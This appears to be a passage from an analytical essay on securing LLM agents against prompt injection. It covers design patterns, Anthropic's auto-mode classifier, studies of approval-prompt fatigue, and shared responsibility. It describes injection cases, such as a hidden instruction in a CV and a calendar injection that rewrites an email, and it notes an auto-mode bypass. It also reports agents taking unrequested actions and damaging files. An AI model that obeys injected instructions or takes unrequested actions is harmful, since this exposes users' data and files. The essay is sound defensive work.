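Many of CaMeL's drawbacks come from trying to secure an agent that can do almost anything. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend giving up some generality so that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that apply this principle to different degrees.

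| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice, if the attacker is the user |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
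| Dual model | One model plans and another, without tools, reads | Change a value that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before reading outside text, as in CaMeL | Change content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the action the request has already triggered |

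Screening CVs, one of the paper's ten case studies, suits the map-reduce design. If a separate model scores each CV and can return only a number, a candidate who hides an instruction in their CV may raise their own score, but cannot see the other CVs or lower their scores. This restriction limits the screening tool very little, since it only needs to score CVs, but would limit an assistant that handles a whole inbox much more.

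### False answers and genuine approvals

None of these designs ensures that the agent's answer is true. OpenAI warns that an injection can still affect the accuracy of ChatGPT's replies in Lockdown Mode. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that emails the user's schedule to their boss, John Doe. An injection in the calendar cannot send the schedule to anyone else, but it can completely rewrite the message to him. Xu and colleagues excluded 20 attack cases per model from their security results because the attacker wanted only to put a sentence in the agent's answer, which CapLite does not defend against.

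Limiting an attacker to putting false information in the model's answer is still a large improvement over letting them steal a whole mailbox. It helps less when someone relies on the answer, as a company does when it uses CV scores to choose whom to interview. The company then needs another check, such as a recruiter who reads the shortlisted CVs.

Strict isolation can also block legitimate work, because it restricts information according to its source. In the refund example, a policy that lets no email authorise a payment also blocks the department head's genuine approval. Some of AgentDojo's banking tasks present the same difficulty, since the agent has to make a payment according to a file.

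Garby and colleagues allow exceptions by letting their agent's program declare a particular piece of outside data trustworthy. The model has to write this into the program before it sees the data, so an injection cannot make it add an exception. With this feature, the agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its policies on, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to make a payment based on the contents of a file, which the attacker had replaced.

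No exception is safe if the attacker controls the document the user has chosen to trust. The organisation can instead record approvals in its expenses system, but this takes more work than changing a setting in the agent, because the department head has to stop approving refunds by email.

### Do these limits work like passkeys?

A passkey protects an account even when a fake login page has deceived its owner. The best limits on agents likewise work even when the model fails to recognize an attack. Both rely on facts and rules set before the attacker's message arrived. CaMeL can refuse to send a document to bob@evil.com even if the quarantined model has wrongly identified that address as Bob's, and Lockdown Mode does not depend on ChatGPT detecting that it is about to leak something.

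CaMeL does not stop a false document from changing an action that its policies allow, just as a passkey does not stop a logged-in employee from wiring money to a fraudster.

The main difference is how much legitimate activity each rule prevents. An account's owner wants to log in at one known address, so a device can refuse every other address without blocking anything the owner wants to do. An agent's user may want it to contact people and open pages that nobody could have listed beforehand. Strict rules can therefore give a narrow agent, such as the CV screener, protection close to that of a passkey while preventing little useful work, but equally strict rules would stop a general assistant from doing many of its tasks.

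Developers can recover some of those tasks by adding a way around the rule, as websites do when they keep passwords for people who cannot use their passkeys. CaMeL, Safe Url and CapLite do this by asking the user to approve the action. An attacker who cannot get past the software may then succeed by getting the user to approve it.

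## Approval prompts and warnings that hand the task back to users

In January 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, a version of its programming agent Claude Code for people who do other kinds of computer work. To reduce the risk of prompt injection, its help page advised users, among other things, to monitor Claude for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, Willison (2026) objected that it is not fair to ask this of people who are not programmers.

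His first session shows why. He asked Cowork which of his unfinished blog posts were closest to being ready, and it ran a dense one-line command and then 44 web searches. A programmer can see that the command only lists recently changed files, but someone who cannot read it does not know what a normal command looks like and so cannot notice a suspicious one.

Willison credited Anthropic with admitting that it could not guarantee safety. Cowork also ran in a sandbox limited to the folders the user had chosen, so the user was not the only barrier. The other tips, such as keeping financial documents out of those folders, were more reasonable because a user can make that decision once and then get on with the work. But watching for suspicious actions requires the kind of vigilance that usable-security researchers criticised, and it falls to the person who knows least about how the agent works.

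### Do people notice when an agent turns against them?

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people agents that the researchers had compromised. Each participant received one of three kinds of warning. In one task, participants chose the best candidate from a set of CVs, one of which contained a hidden instruction to the agent. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual.

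| Warning | Share who noticed anything unusual |
|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

The paper reports the sizes of the three groups inconsistently, and the difference between the last two rows could easily be chance. But the alert appeared when something was wrong, unlike many real alerts, and three-quarters of the people who worked with it still noticed nothing.

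The alert helped most when the output was easy to check. In a cover letter writing task, 40% of people shown the alert noticed a problem, compared with 6.3% of those shown only the opening notice. In an email management task, the figures were 15% and 9.3%. Technical expertise did not help. Some people who missed the attack said the alerts had made them feel safer, and employees in one of the phishing trials had reacted the same way to a training page.

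Warnings also lose their effect with repetition, which psychologists call habituation. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, studied it with brain scans, eye tracking and a three-week field experiment. By the end of the experiment, people heeded permission warnings much less, but the decline was slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) reports that such changes led people to heed warnings 20% more of the time. Changing a warning's appearance may get people to look at it again, but it will not help them understand a command they cannot read.

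### Approving every action

Claude Code used to ask users for approval before it ran most commands or changed files. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, and a perfect reviewer would have approved those too, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness.

Other evidence is harder to explain away. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, only 47.7% said they read them carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that an agent that needs a click every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

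Many of these people are careful in other parts of their work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. This may be because heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more prompts, but the result gives little support to the idea that awareness makes people careful.

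Herley's argument about users' time and effort also applies to approval prompts. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous and that it takes ten seconds to read a prompt properly. A user who reads every prompt and never makes a mistake spends about 28 hours reading for each dangerous command they stop. That may be worth it when the agent can delete a company's customer records, but not when it is tidying a folder of drafts. If people have a limited compliance budget, reading the prompts also uses up effort they might have spent on a more useful precaution.

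Even careful reading may not be enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. One such command, "python3 setup.py", looks routine, but it runs whatever code setup.py contains.

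Some harmful actions look harmless even when the approval prompt describes them in full. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action itself may not contain the information a user needs. Emailing a summary to a supplier is ordinary work unless the agent put confidential prices into the summary several steps earlier. The user would have to remember or look up those steps before each approval.

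### One dangerous command

Anthropic also tested whether people refuse dangerous commands. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code. Once in each session, it replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode, which uses a classifier in place of the user's approval, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

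| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed every command alongside auto mode, with either able to block it, together they would have stopped six more commands than auto mode alone, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, so those commands seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

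Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after seeing 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot explain most of the failures, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even when they were fresh.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, and they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. They had no files of their own to lose, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do any damage. A developer also knows which commands are normal in a familiar project. The 13.6% figure is therefore probably too low for a careful developer working on something that matters. It may be about right, or even too high, for someone who has clicked "approve" every working day for months. The study cannot settle this, but it shows that an approval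 prompt alone does not make a competent person stop and read.

The comparison was also easier for the classifier than a real attack would be, because the dangerous command appeared without any preparation, whereas an attacker could make it look like the next step in the work. And it measured only how many dangerous commands each side stopped, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

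Anthropic reports that, among real sessions its safety systems had already flagged, a model found serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. These rates do not apply to ordinary sessions. The figures give no sign that manual approval was safer. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval because their work was risky, so the figures cannot show that auto mode caused the difference.

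### A second model instead of the user

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026. From version 2.1.283, it was the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the mode decides what the agent may do.

1. Reading files and editing those inside the project go ahead without review, since the user can undo edits.
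2. Before most other actions, such as running a command or fetching a web page, a fast classifier answers yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If it says no, a slower check reasons about the same action and makes the final decision.
4. The agent learns why an action was blocked and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

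The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages and files the agent has read or the agent's own explanations. An attacker who deceives the agent therefore cannot easily influence the classifier as well. If text on a web page leads the agent to try to send passwords to a stranger, the classifier receives only the proposed action and the user's messages, in which the user never asked for it.

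The best argument for auto mode is that it takes the job of approving commands away from people who were doing it badly and could not reasonably do it well. The classifier blocked as many commands late in a session as early on. False alarms do little harm, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task. In an early test, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

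Anthropic can also improve the classifier for everyone at once. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, spent two weeks attacking it with synthetic examples. After Anthropic strengthened it, the share of attacks it missed, including attacks Anthropic had never seen, fell from 12% to 7%. None of the 720 injection attempts in the evaluation succeeded against auto mode.

But auto mode still depends on spotting dangerous actions, with a model doing the checking instead of the user. In the test with paid testers, it missed 11% of commands that Anthropic described as clearly dangerous. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, its true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

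In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user asked an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier could mistake this for consent to overwrite the code's shared history. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code and two rival products, and reports that they do better with an explicit statement of what the user has authorised. This is encouraging because users are well placed to say what they want done, even when they cannot tell whether a command is safe.

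In response to Anthropic's announcement, Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He still wants independent confirmation of the results, and he would rather run agents where they cannot reach any data or tools that could cause harm. Rehberger's reported bypass of auto mode, which was not a classic prompt injection, led Willison (2026) to conclude in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that only a sandbox is safe when an attacker may be involved.

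Anthropic objects that sandboxes take a lot of work, because someone has to configure each new capability, and that giving an agent network access breaks its isolation. Users who find this too much trouble may turn off all protection, as many already did with approval prompts. Auto mode is a clear improvement for these users. It also works well with a sandbox, which limits the damage from harmful actions that auto mode's classifier misses, while the classifier can stop harmful actions that the sandbox permits.

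When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that someone who carefully approved every action would arguably be worse off with it. Results from the paid testers suggest that such people are rare, but the default now applies to them too. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is much less work than reviewing everything, and people may be able to do it.

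### Questions only the user can answer

Claude Code users do read some of what it shows them. They reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. Most of these rejections are probably unrelated to security, so they don't show that people would catch an attack. But users see a plan once, in ordinary language, and judge whether it is what they wanted. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists approving a plan instead of each step as one way to reduce fatigue. If the agent writes the plan before it reads any outside text, as in CaMeL, the user also knows that no injection has influenced it.

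An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests that users respond better to approval prompts when the prompts are better designed. Each of the 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions with no attacker involved, and seven of them went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money.

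People asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands blocked in Anthropic's study. The two tests differ in many ways, but "post publicly that you are travelling" is surely easier to judge than a line of code. About 79% blocked that post, while only 12% stopped the assistant from calling the airport to confirm a flight. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since a user is entitled to decide that an unrequested phone call is a good idea.

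Yan also tested a model that allowed eight actions automatically and referred the other ten to the user. Those ten included all seven unrequested actions, which people approved 46% of the time. Better filtering can therefore reduce the number of prompts without improving people's answers to them.

A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose the seemingly cautious "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. That option only postpones the decision until the user is busy, and the group approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. As a result, they blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, the worst result of the three groups.

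*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a model of a reviewer who gets tired. Because the reviewer's attention is limited, asking about more actions can make a system less safe. The paper did not test people, but the falling refusal rate in Anthropic's study supports its main assumption. Testers in that study missed most dangerous commands even when they were fresh, so asking less often is not enough, and the questions also have to be ones users can answer.

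In the travel refund example discussed earlier, an agent could ask the accounts clerk, "This email says the department head approved the refund. Proceed?" The clerk has no more information than the agent, so the question only shifts the blame to the clerk. The agent could instead ask the department head, "Did you approve a $400 travel refund for this employee?" The department head can answer in seconds without looking for signs of deception.

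Asking the user makes sense in a few other cases, such as sending a document to an address the user has never written to, or deleting something that nobody can restore. The prompt should show the full address or the exact files, and ordinary software should write it, because a deceived agent could describe the action misleadingly. These prompts also have to be rare, because if the department head gets fifty a day, she will approve even the important ones by reflex.

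### Shared responsibility

Companies that make agents often say that users share responsibility for security. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, divides this responsibility among developers, deployers and users. Developers are to keep working on defences against prompt injection. Deployers can use sandboxes, restrict access and monitor for unusual behaviour. Users decide what to use agents for and which permissions to grant or revoke.

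This is more careful than the advice to Cowork's users. It says guidance should match what each party controls, and it does not ask users to detect injections continuously. It warns that approvals people click through may create "the illusion of oversight", and suggests people might step in only for consequential, sensitive or uncertain actions.

Users can do part of what the forum asks, such as choosing a folder, declining to connect their bank account, or disconnecting a tool they no longer need. Many already have firm views on what access to allow. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% of practitioners ruled out ever letting an agent see sensitive data, and 58.9% ruled out email and other personal information.

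Other parts are much harder. The forum says the potential damage from a failure "scales directly" with the trust and permissions a user has granted. That is true, but the user grants them through a product someone else designed. An email assistant needs access to email, so a user who connects a mailbox is using the product as intended. To see the danger, the user would have to recognise the lethal trifecta, even though each of its three parts seems reasonable alone. The forum wants to give users the knowledge to manage such risks, which would make security depend on user education again.

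The forum also expects confirmation before high-stakes actions so that users can catch errors, including those caused by malicious injections. This works when the prompt shows a fact the user can check, such as an unfamiliar bank account, but works badly when the user has to reconstruct what the agent has read and why it proposed the action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that users already have to pursue their own goal while approving actions, checking the agent's accuracy, judging its safety and foreseeing the consequences. It argues that a person in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if they can independently see what is happening in the loop.

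A fair division of responsibility would leave users the decisions that depend on what they want and developers the decisions that depend on how attacks work. A user can decide whether an assistant may send email to people outside the company. If the user says no, software should enforce that even if a prompt injection succeeds. If the user says yes, the developer still has to limit what a stranger's message can make the assistant send.
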